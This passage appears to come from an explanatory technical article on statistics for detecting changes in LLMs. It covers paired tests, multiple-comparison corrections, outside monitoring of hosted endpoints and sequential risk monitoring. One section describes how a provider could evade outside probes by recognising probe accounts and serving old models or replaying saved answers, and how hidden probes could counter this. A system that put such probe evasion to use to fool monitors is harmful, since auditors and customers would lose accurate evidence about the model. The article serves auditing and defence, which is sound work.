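The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on 12,032 exam questions. If the questions had been independent, 432 would have been enough to tell the models apart. But the gap between the models came mostly from certain subjects, and after Kotawala allowed for that, the number required rose to 13,621, more than the test contains. Fifty rewordings of one refund question in a regression suite aren't independent either.

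### Pairing the answers

The calculation for 90% and 88% also ignores the fact that both versions answered the same 500 questions. Easy questions are easy for both and hard ones hard for both, so much of the data noise cancels when one compares the answers question by question. Suppose the results are these:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 430 | 20 |
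| Wrong before | 10 | 40 |

The 470 questions on which nothing changed say nothing about which version is better. That leaves 30, of which 20 are newly wrong and 10 newly right. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each of the 30 was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of a test that the statistician McNemar introduced in 1947 computes how often 30 fair tosses come out at least as lopsided as 20 to 10:

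$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=20}^{30} \binom{30}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.099$$

The evidence is a good deal stronger than the unpaired calculation suggested, with a p-value of 0.10 in place of 0.31, but it still falls short of the usual 5% threshold. How strong it is depends on the number of changed answers, even when the drop is the same 2 points:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Two-sided p |
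|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.39 |

The factor of 2 in the formula accounts for improvements as well as declines. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out because it tests only whether a compressed model has got worse. Without it, the p-value for 20 against 10 halves to 0.049, which would set off an alarm at the 5% level. Either version is legitimate if the team chooses it before seeing the results. If the team looks at the direction of the change first and then tests only for that direction, its false alarm rate doubles to 10%. The choice of test also mattered on a public leaderboard, where Kotawala found that a gap of 0.46 points between two models had a p-value of 0.049 by the usual approximation to McNemar's test and 0.054 by the exact test. Results this close to the 5% threshold deserve another run,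 whether they fall above or below it.

McNemar's test uses one answer per question. If a team has several answers per question, it can average them and apply a paired t-test, as Arnob did. Wang estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired single answers, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the 5% significance level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

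A team can also save money by dropping questions whose marks never change. Kübler and colleagues show that this does not reduce the test's statistical power, and they cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose marks tend to flip. Unstable questions can be easy to find. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Dropping stable questions suits a search for slight losses in accuracy, but it is riskier for safety checks, where a serious fault may make the model fail a question it has always handled correctly.

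### False alarms from many comparisons

A monitoring dashboard rarely has just one number. Suppose a company tracks 40 metrics, such as accuracy by topic, refusal rate and reply length, and tests each one daily at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 60 a month. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Metrics that share the same traffic tend to move together, so in practice the alarms will bunch on some days, but the average is still two. Engineers who investigate 60 false alarms a month will soon stop investigating. (Testing the same growing pile of data again and again creates false alarms too, and needs different methods.)

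The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 metrics each p-value must be at or below 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. This limits the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. But a test that would catch a real change 80% of the time without the correction catches it only about a third of the time with it. Kotawala calculates that, for a family of 40 comparisons, getting back to 80% takes about 2.11 times as many questions.

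Two other corrections miss fewer real changes. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 40, the next with 0.05 ÷ 39 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer metrics. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/40$ and flags the $k$ smallest. If five metrics have p-values of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006, and the other 35 are all above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm flag the first two and Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five. Benjamini–Hochberg's looser guarantee is usually the better choice for a dashboard that only prompts someone to take a look, but an alarm that triggers an automatic rollback justifies a stricter one.

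None of these corrections helps with a bad baseline. If a company compares every day's score with a single earlier run that scored high by chance, the false alarms will recur daily and seem to confirm each other. In Verne's figures, a 3-point rule would have flagged four of the other nine runs as regressions if either of the two 86.0% runs had been the baseline, but none if either of the 83.3% runs had been. The average of several runs is a safer baseline. Arnob also recommends a control arm, which means rerunning the old version alongside the new one, as in a canary release. This is possible only while the old version is still available.

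## Watching model providers from outside: tests on hundreds of live endpoints

When a provider replaces a model, customers and outside auditors can no longer run the old version, but they still have any outputs they saved. They can send the same prompts again and test whether the new outputs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Cost has been the main obstacle to monitoring providers from outside. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench, which ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published three cheaper methods and tried them on commercial endpoints. One compares samples of text, one uses the log probabilities of a single token, and one uses prompts for which two tokens are about equally likely to come next.

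### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples of output. In their main set-up, the tester asks the endpoint to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia at temperature 1 and collects about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. To find out whether the endpoint has changed, the tester compares this sample with one collected from the same endpoint on an earlier date. For an open-weight model, whose weights are published, the tester can instead run those weights and check whether the endpoint's output matches theirs.

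The test measures how far apart the samples are by a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two reference answers to the same prompt, $q$ and $q'$ are two answers from the endpoint, and $k$ is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers match at 24% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 28%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 20%. The discrepancy is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.12. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.12 is more than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the discrepancy is at least that large.

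Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had altered, either by adding watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written) or by quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer digits so that the models are cheaper to run). With ten answers per prompt, the test detected the alteration 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

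In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Because running these models with 16-bit weights is common and accepted, they flagged an endpoint only if its text differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

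Some of the differences were large. The output of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's version also produced less varied text. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it named the same publisher and year in all three samples printed in the paper, while the samples from Meta's weights differed. Either different weights or a different sampling setting could cause this.

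*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results for the method. When smaller models were quantized, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, the rate expected by chance for a test at the 5% level. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce a false result. The two papers probably disagree partly because they used different models and kinds of quantization. A failed test shows only that the text differs from the reference, and a pass is weak evidence that the weights are the original.

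The same measure also works on outputs other than prose. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools a model chooses when it acts as an agent. This may suit a company whose product depends more on those choices than on wording.

### Log probabilities of one token

Log probabilities carry much more information per request than text does, because they also cover tokens that the model did not pick. Chauvin and colleagues' method, log probability tracking, works as follows:

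1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these. The tester repeats the request, ten times in the laboratory tests.
2. Some tokens appear in one response's list but not in another's. Where a token is missing, the tester fills in the lowest log probability in that response, because the true value cannot be higher.
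3. The tester averages each token's log probability over the old responses and over the new ones, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

For $n$ tokens, with old averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and new averages $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose only two tokens appear, and their average log probabilities move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.62 and −1.05. Then $S$ = (0.12 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.135. Since log probabilities fluctuate anyway, the tester uses a permutation test to check whether 0.135 is unusual. The tester pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recomputes $S$ and repeats. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value of at least 0.135, the p-value is 0.004.

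A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the response to almost any prompt, including one unrelated to the purpose of the change. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than "x".

### TinyChange

Comparing methods fairly requires models with known changes of known size. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are trained further on real conversations, for between 1 and 512 steps of one example each. Others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. Five small open models gave 290 altered copies. The team mixed its log probability requests with random user prompts so that the log probabilities fluctuated as they would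 on a busy live server.

They compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a conventional benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Accuracy here means the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

| | Algebra questions | Model Equality Testing | Log probability tracking |
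|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.802–0.944 | 0.612–0.731 | 0.864–0.958 |
| Input tokens per test | 210,000 | 29,000 | 28 |
| Output tokens per test | 9,900 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Cost per year, sampling hourly | $332 | $146 | $0.14 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so it is uncertain whether log probability tracking is more accurate overall. The difference in cost is clear, and the difference in sensitivity is also large for some kinds of change. When the team removed weights, log probability tracking was reliable (an AUC of at least 0.9) with as few as one weight in 1,024 removed. The algebra questions reached that level only when one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

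At the prices the paper uses, the $0.14 pays for one response an hour. A test that compares ten old responses with ten new ones therefore has to wait ten hours after a change to fill the second group. A full test every hour would cost more, though still only a few dollars a year.

All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular, low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts the model through a small set of added numbers. In one model, a step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

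### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints, sending requests every hour for more than four months in 2025. Across all endpoints, this added up to 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly checks. The usual 5% significance level would have been far too loose, because chance alone would have caused nearly 19,000 false alarms.

Their alarm rule was much stricter. Each hour, they computed $S$ by comparing one window of 24 responses with the window next to it. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running average over 100 values, and above 1.0. The first condition prevents constant alarms from endpoints that are always noisy, and the second excludes small shifts on very steady endpoints. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

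| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate per endpoint was also higher. The companies in the table that mainly host open-weight models had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. Publishing a model's weights evidently does not guarantee that a hosted version will behave consistently, because the host can still change how it runs the model.

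The absence of alarms for OpenAI is probably more than luck. At the average rate across all providers, 6.9 years of observation should have produced about six alarms, and if changes happened independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. They aren't fully independent, since one decision by a provider can affect many endpoints. OpenAI's endpoints may still have changed, because the alarm threshold, an $S$ of 1.0, means that the probabilities of the returned tokens moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The laboratory tests could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but a change that small would usually be far below this threshold. The field study therefore counts large shifts in log probabilities and provides little evidence about small ones.

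The 37 alarms may not all have been real changes. Nobody outside the providers knows when the models changed, so the team cannot calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The team also notes that two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid versions of a model, so those probably count the same event twice.

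### Border inputs

Log probability tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities, and in Chauvin and colleagues' survey of OpenRouter, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text, called black-box border input tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely first token of the answer.

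Ties are useful because a low temperature exaggerates small differences. If the scores of two leading tokens differ by $\Delta$, the model picks the higher one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

At a tie, $\Delta = 0$ and the model picks each token half the time, whatever the temperature. Now suppose an update raises one score by 0.01, which is a tiny change:

| Temperature | Leading token, if it was tied before | Leading token, if it was already ahead by 1 |
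|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | over 99.99%, almost no change |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100%, no visible change |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100%, no visible change |

At temperature 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the change reliably on either prompt. Near temperature 0, a handful of answers is enough on the tied prompt, but on the other prompt the model gives the same answer before and after the change.

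The theory in the paper generalises this. For two tokens, the information that each answer carries about a small change $\delta$ in the gap is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at ¼, so the expression grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If one token is ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the expression falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of tokens and call it a phase transition.

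Computers round the scores, which makes exact ties more likely than they would be with unlimited digits, and small run-to-run fluctuations on a busy server can tip a near-tie either way. The team searched for border inputs by brute force, sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that gave more than one answer. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then sampled each border input 50 times to record a baseline.

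### Why one border input is not enough

The simplest way to use a border input is to sample it a few times later and raise an alarm if one of the recorded tokens has disappeared. With two tied tokens and three samples, the chance that all three happen to be the same token is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

An unchanged model would therefore raise a false alarm on a quarter of checks. If a monitor watches five prompts and raises an alarm when any of them loses a token, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

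Pooling the prompts solves this. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each prompt's new answers were from its baseline and averaged over five prompts. Their distance measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in the tokens' frequencies. If the baseline is 50/50 and the three new answers split two to one, the distance is 1/6. If all three are the same, it is 1/2. An unchanged model gives a mixture of the two, averaging about 1/4 in this ideal case, while a model whose ties have all broken gives 1/2 on every prompt. An unchanged model would give 1/2 on all five prompts by chance only once in 1,024 checks (4⁵). Spreading the samples over several prompts is also a better use of money, since ten samples of each of five prompts did better in the team's tests than 50 samples of one.

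On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, sampling five prompts three times each reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. That cost covers all 15 responses every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 above. The best competing text-only method, a temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

For the field trial, the team searched an earlier set of 93 endpoints for border inputs and monitored the 53 where they found some. They took three samples per prompt once a day for 23 days. To rule out brief flukes, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition.

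One of the eight alarms has a documented cause. In January 2026 Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many weights. B3IT therefore detected a real change. The company's public documentation mentions the redirect, but a customer who had not read it would still have received a different model under the old name. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that two other alarms, for DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar swap, because Together AI announced one for that model in the same month. This is weak evidence, since the announcement came from a different company. They offer no explanation for the other five.

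Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. This doesn't show that changes have become more frequent, because the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, and 23 days is a short time.

### What an alarm means

None of these methods measures whether a model has got worse. Gao and colleagues compared text distance with accuracy on a set of programming problems, where they knew which answers were right. Differences in accuracy between pairs of endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their text distance. Some pairs produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both were failing in different ways.

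The log probability statistic can be even less related to what users notice. It counts every returned token equally, so a token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3% adds as much to $S$ as one that rises from 20% to 60%, though users would almost never see the rarer token. One of the 37 alarms came from an endpoint at Chutes where the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

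A change of hardware can also trigger an alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Nobody had altered the model. This is one of the few alarms that a provider has explained.

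Leshin and colleagues also monitored several hosts of the same open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint never triggered an alarm, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's did. When an endpoint seems to change every few hours, the host is more likely to be spreading requests over machines that are set up differently than deploying a new model each time. This variation may be a good reason for a customer to avoid the endpoint, but it is not a lasting change in behaviour.

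Small changes take longer to confirm. Stability Monitor accumulates evidence over successive checks, so the evidence for a weak but persistent shift eventually crosses the threshold. In tests on the team's own server, it detected a new model, new serving software or quantization at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

Methods that are very sensitive to change are poor at identifying its cause. A tester who mainly suspects that a cheaper model has replaced the advertised one needs a probe that ignores small changes. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the limits of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. In controlled tests, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and raised no false alarms on unchanged models. It then found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints were inconsistent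 with the advertised model. Most of these seven were for expensive Claude models, but the finding covers only resellers, not Anthropic's own service.

When an alarm goes off, it makes sense for a company that builds on a hosted model to run its regression suite. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log probability tracking this way, as a cheap hourly check that triggers a fuller investigation. The suite shows whether the product got worse, and if it did, the time of the alarm helps the company distinguish the provider's changes from its own.

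### Blocked and recognised probes

These methods work only while the provider keeps answering their requests. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject log probability requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when sent through OpenRouter, which stopped the one-token probes there. The limit did not apply to OpenAI's own service, so it may have had nothing to do with monitoring, but it shows how easily a provider can block these methods, even by accident.

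Newer models also give outside testers less access. B3IT failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because their models reason before answering and the service hides that reasoning, which includes the first token. GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. This rules out log probability tracking and removes most of the sensitivity of border inputs, so customers have to compare longer samples of text instead.

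Contracts can be an obstacle too. For *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) read the terms of nine model providers and found that six had clauses that could restrict independent testing. Of these six, only Cohere's terms explicitly mentioned benchmarking. The other five providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

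A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the probes. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, and the provider could keep the old model running for that account alone or replay saved answers. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would probably create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update. Their argument about a large company's incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't technically prevent a provider from evading the test.

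Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that an auditor publish some probes, so that others can repeat the check, and keep the rest private and replace them over time. The auditor would send the private probes from varied accounts and locations and make them look like ordinary traffic. If the private probes showed a change and the public ones did not, the auditor would have reason to think that the provider had adapted to the public set. These probes cost more than a single-letter probe. They also give less certainty than their designers would like, because a provider might recognise the private ones too.

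### Whether the evaluated model is still the one in use

Change detection matters for audits as well as for catching broken products. Suppose an auditor reports in January that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a certain crime, and another team measures 95% in June. The first result may have been wrong, the second team may have tested differently, or the model may have changed. Nobody can choose between these explanations without knowing whether both teams tested the same system.

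Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. An identifier, such as a model name, is stable over a context (a set of times, places and users) if it leads to the same configuration everywhere in that context. The configuration is the whole service, not only the weights. They call a safety claim "bound" if its identifier is stable wherever people rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the auditor tested, but later readers cannot find out whether they are using that system.

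Software developers solved this problem with hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file does. A security report can include the hash of the file it concerns, so anyone can check whether they have the same file. A model's name doesn't allow this check, because it can stay the same when the model changes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also found no way for an outsider to connect an answer from a provider's service to the published safety evaluation of the model that produced it. This was true of all nine providers they examined, although seven publish quantitative safety results.

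OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not say which of the dated versions offered by the service, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, it covers. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the model customers use. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released version. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, and a customer has no independent way to confirm that the service runs the version in the report.

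The argument is strongest where a name openly moves from one model to another, and harder to apply to a pinned version. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they don't define "materially". Their main evidence is the variety of backend fingerprints that OpenAI returned. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, they recorded 129 different fingerprints between March and May 2026, and the most common one accounted for only about a tenth of the responses. If every new fingerprint invalidated earlier audits, no audit of a hosted model would stay valid for a day. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the log probabilities of the same version from June to December 2025 and found no change large enough to trigger their alarm. The periods don't overlap, so the two results don't conflict, but together they suggest that much of the variety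 in fingerprints has little effect on the output.

Behavioural tests can supply part of the missing definition. An auditor could state in advance which probes to repeat and how large a difference would make the old result unreliable, then treat the claim as current until the probes show a difference that large. The auditor would have evidence about the endpoint's output without being certain of its configuration, and would still miss a change that affected only requests unlike the probes.

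Some services could technically offer a stronger guarantee. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and lets customers request old versions by that hash. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other six hosts or nine providers they examined. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request, and only the signed hardware proofs that Ristea and Mavroudis propose would remove that need for trust.

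## Testing live traffic against a fixed risk threshold

Live traffic includes requests that fixed probes miss, but it changes from day to day, and nobody has marked the answers in advance. Many monitoring tools work without marked answers by comparing recent traffic with older traffic and reporting any difference. A more useful monitor estimates how often the model fails and raises an alarm only when that rate passes a risk threshold, which is a limit fixed in advance that requires a set response when crossed.

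### Alarms for any shift

The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, sorts data into bins and compares each bin's share before ($p_k$) and after ($q_k$):

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose 50% of a chatbot's answers used to be short, 30% medium and 20% long, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The short answers contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, the medium ones nothing, and the long ones 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041. The total is about 0.063. Teams usually investigate at 0.1, so they would miss this change even though long answers have become 50% more common.

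The index does not account for sample size. With 100 answers in each period, chance alone would produce a value of 0.063 or more about one time in five, but with 10,000 it would almost never do so.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does allow for sample size. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here that gap is at least 10 percentage points, because 50% of the old answers and 40% of the new ones are short. At the 5% level, the test flags gaps of about 19 points or more with 100 answers per period, 6 points with 1,000 and 0.6 points with 100,000. On a busy service it will therefore flag differences too small to matter.

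To measure changes in the content of texts, each text has to be turned into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that groups the baseline embeddings into clusters, assigns each new text to the nearest cluster, and measures how far each cluster's share of the texts has moved from the baseline. In tests on news posts, online comments and product reviews, sensitivity improved with more clusters but levelled off at between 6 and 10. The method had run for 18 months in the monitoring product of Fiddler AI, where four of the five researchers worked. Because the clusters stay fixed, the method counts an entirely new topic under the nearest old one.

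None of these alarms measures harm. Longer answers may be padded or more thorough, and a model can start giving wrong drug doses in answers of the usual length on the usual topics. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem using a program that reads handwritten digits. They gave it digits that they had blurred, moved or overlaid with a zigzag. Moving a digit is arguably the least damaging of these changes for a human reader, yet it was the only one that consistently raised the program's error rate past their limit. They also tested a general shift detector that used the correct labels, and it reacted in much the same way to a slow drift that did little damage as to one that badly reduced accuracy.

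### Alarms for harm

The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starts with a loss for each answer, such as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The risk is the average loss. The operator chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, and the monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Here $U_0$ is an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk and $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the live risk after $t$ answers, so uncertainty in either estimate counts in the model's favour.

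That makes the real margin wider than the tolerance. In one of their simulations, 1,000 baseline examples put $U_0$ about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the measured baseline error rate were 10%, the lower bound on live risk would have to pass 17.5%, and the live error rate would have to be higher still. A larger baseline sample brings $U_0$ closer to the measured error rate.

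The operator can also use an absolute limit, such as accuracy below 80%. This catches errors that build up over successive updates. With only a relative limit, an operator that records a new baseline after every update could let errors rise by almost 5 points each time without raising an alarm.

### Why daily checks need a different test

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate if the team fixes the sample size beforehand and tests once. If the team instead retests all the accumulated answers each day, every test adds another chance of a false alarm. With equal daily batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if the team keeps testing indefinitely.

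The team could divide the 5% among the days, as Bonferroni's correction divides it among metrics. Since monitoring has no planned end, the shares have to shrink over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas examine one scheme in which the share for day $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, so by day 30 a p-value would have to be below about 0.00003. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much data successive tests share. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, it gave much looser bounds than a method designed for continual checking.

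Such a method is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at one chosen moment. Each interval in the sequence is wider than an ordinary one, but the team can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. The bound $L_t$ comes from a confidence sequence. MAPIE, an open-source library, implements the whole procedure.

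### A betting test with numbers

The same guarantee can come from an imaginary gambler. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test a fixed threshold this way. Suppose an operator allows at most 10% bad answers. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each answer, before anyone grades it, that the rate of bad answers is above the limit:

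$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \bigl(1 + \lambda (z_t - 0.10)\bigr)$$

$M_t$ is the gambler's money after $t$ answers, $z_t$ is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 2$, a good answer multiplies the money by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a bad one multiplies it by 1 + 1.8 = 2.8.

If exactly 10% of answers are bad, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If fewer are bad, the gambler loses on average. If 30% are bad, the average multiplier is 1.4.

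In a fair or losing game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units (Ville's inequality). If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in such a game. With the alarm set at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the operator looks.

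| Answer | Grade | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.80 |
| 2 | Bad | 2.24 |
| 3 | Good | 1.79 |
| 4 | Good | 1.43 |
| 5 | Bad | 4.01 |
| 6 | Bad | 11.24 |
| 7 | Good | 8.99 |
| 8 | Bad | 25.18 |

The alarm comes at the eighth answer, when the betting test only just passes its 5% level. An ordinary test planned for exactly eight answers would have given a p-value of 0.005 for four bad ones. The betting test gives weaker evidence from the same answers because it allows a check after every answer.

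The best bet depends on the true rate of bad answers. At 30%, the gambler typically reaches 20 units after about 20 answers. At 20%, the same bet takes about 110 answers, while a smaller one, with $\lambda = 1.1$, takes about 67. The operator can adjust $\lambda$ between answers, provided each bet depends only on earlier answers. $\lambda$ must stay below 10, because at 10 a single good answer would leave the gambler with nothing.

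This test is slow to raise an alarm after a long good record. If 5% of answers are bad, the gambler's money typically falls to about a ten-millionth of a unit after 100 answers. If the rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 125 more answers, instead of 20 without that record. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas has the same weakness when the risk changes over time, because it tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If a model runs at 5% errors for 90 days and at 15% afterwards, the average takes another 90 days to reach 10%.

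One proposed remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a much weaker guarantee. At the 5% setting, the average time before a false alarm is at least 20 steps, whereas a single test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) adapts harmful-shift testing to detect changes that happen at an unknown time, and its method detects larger harms sooner.

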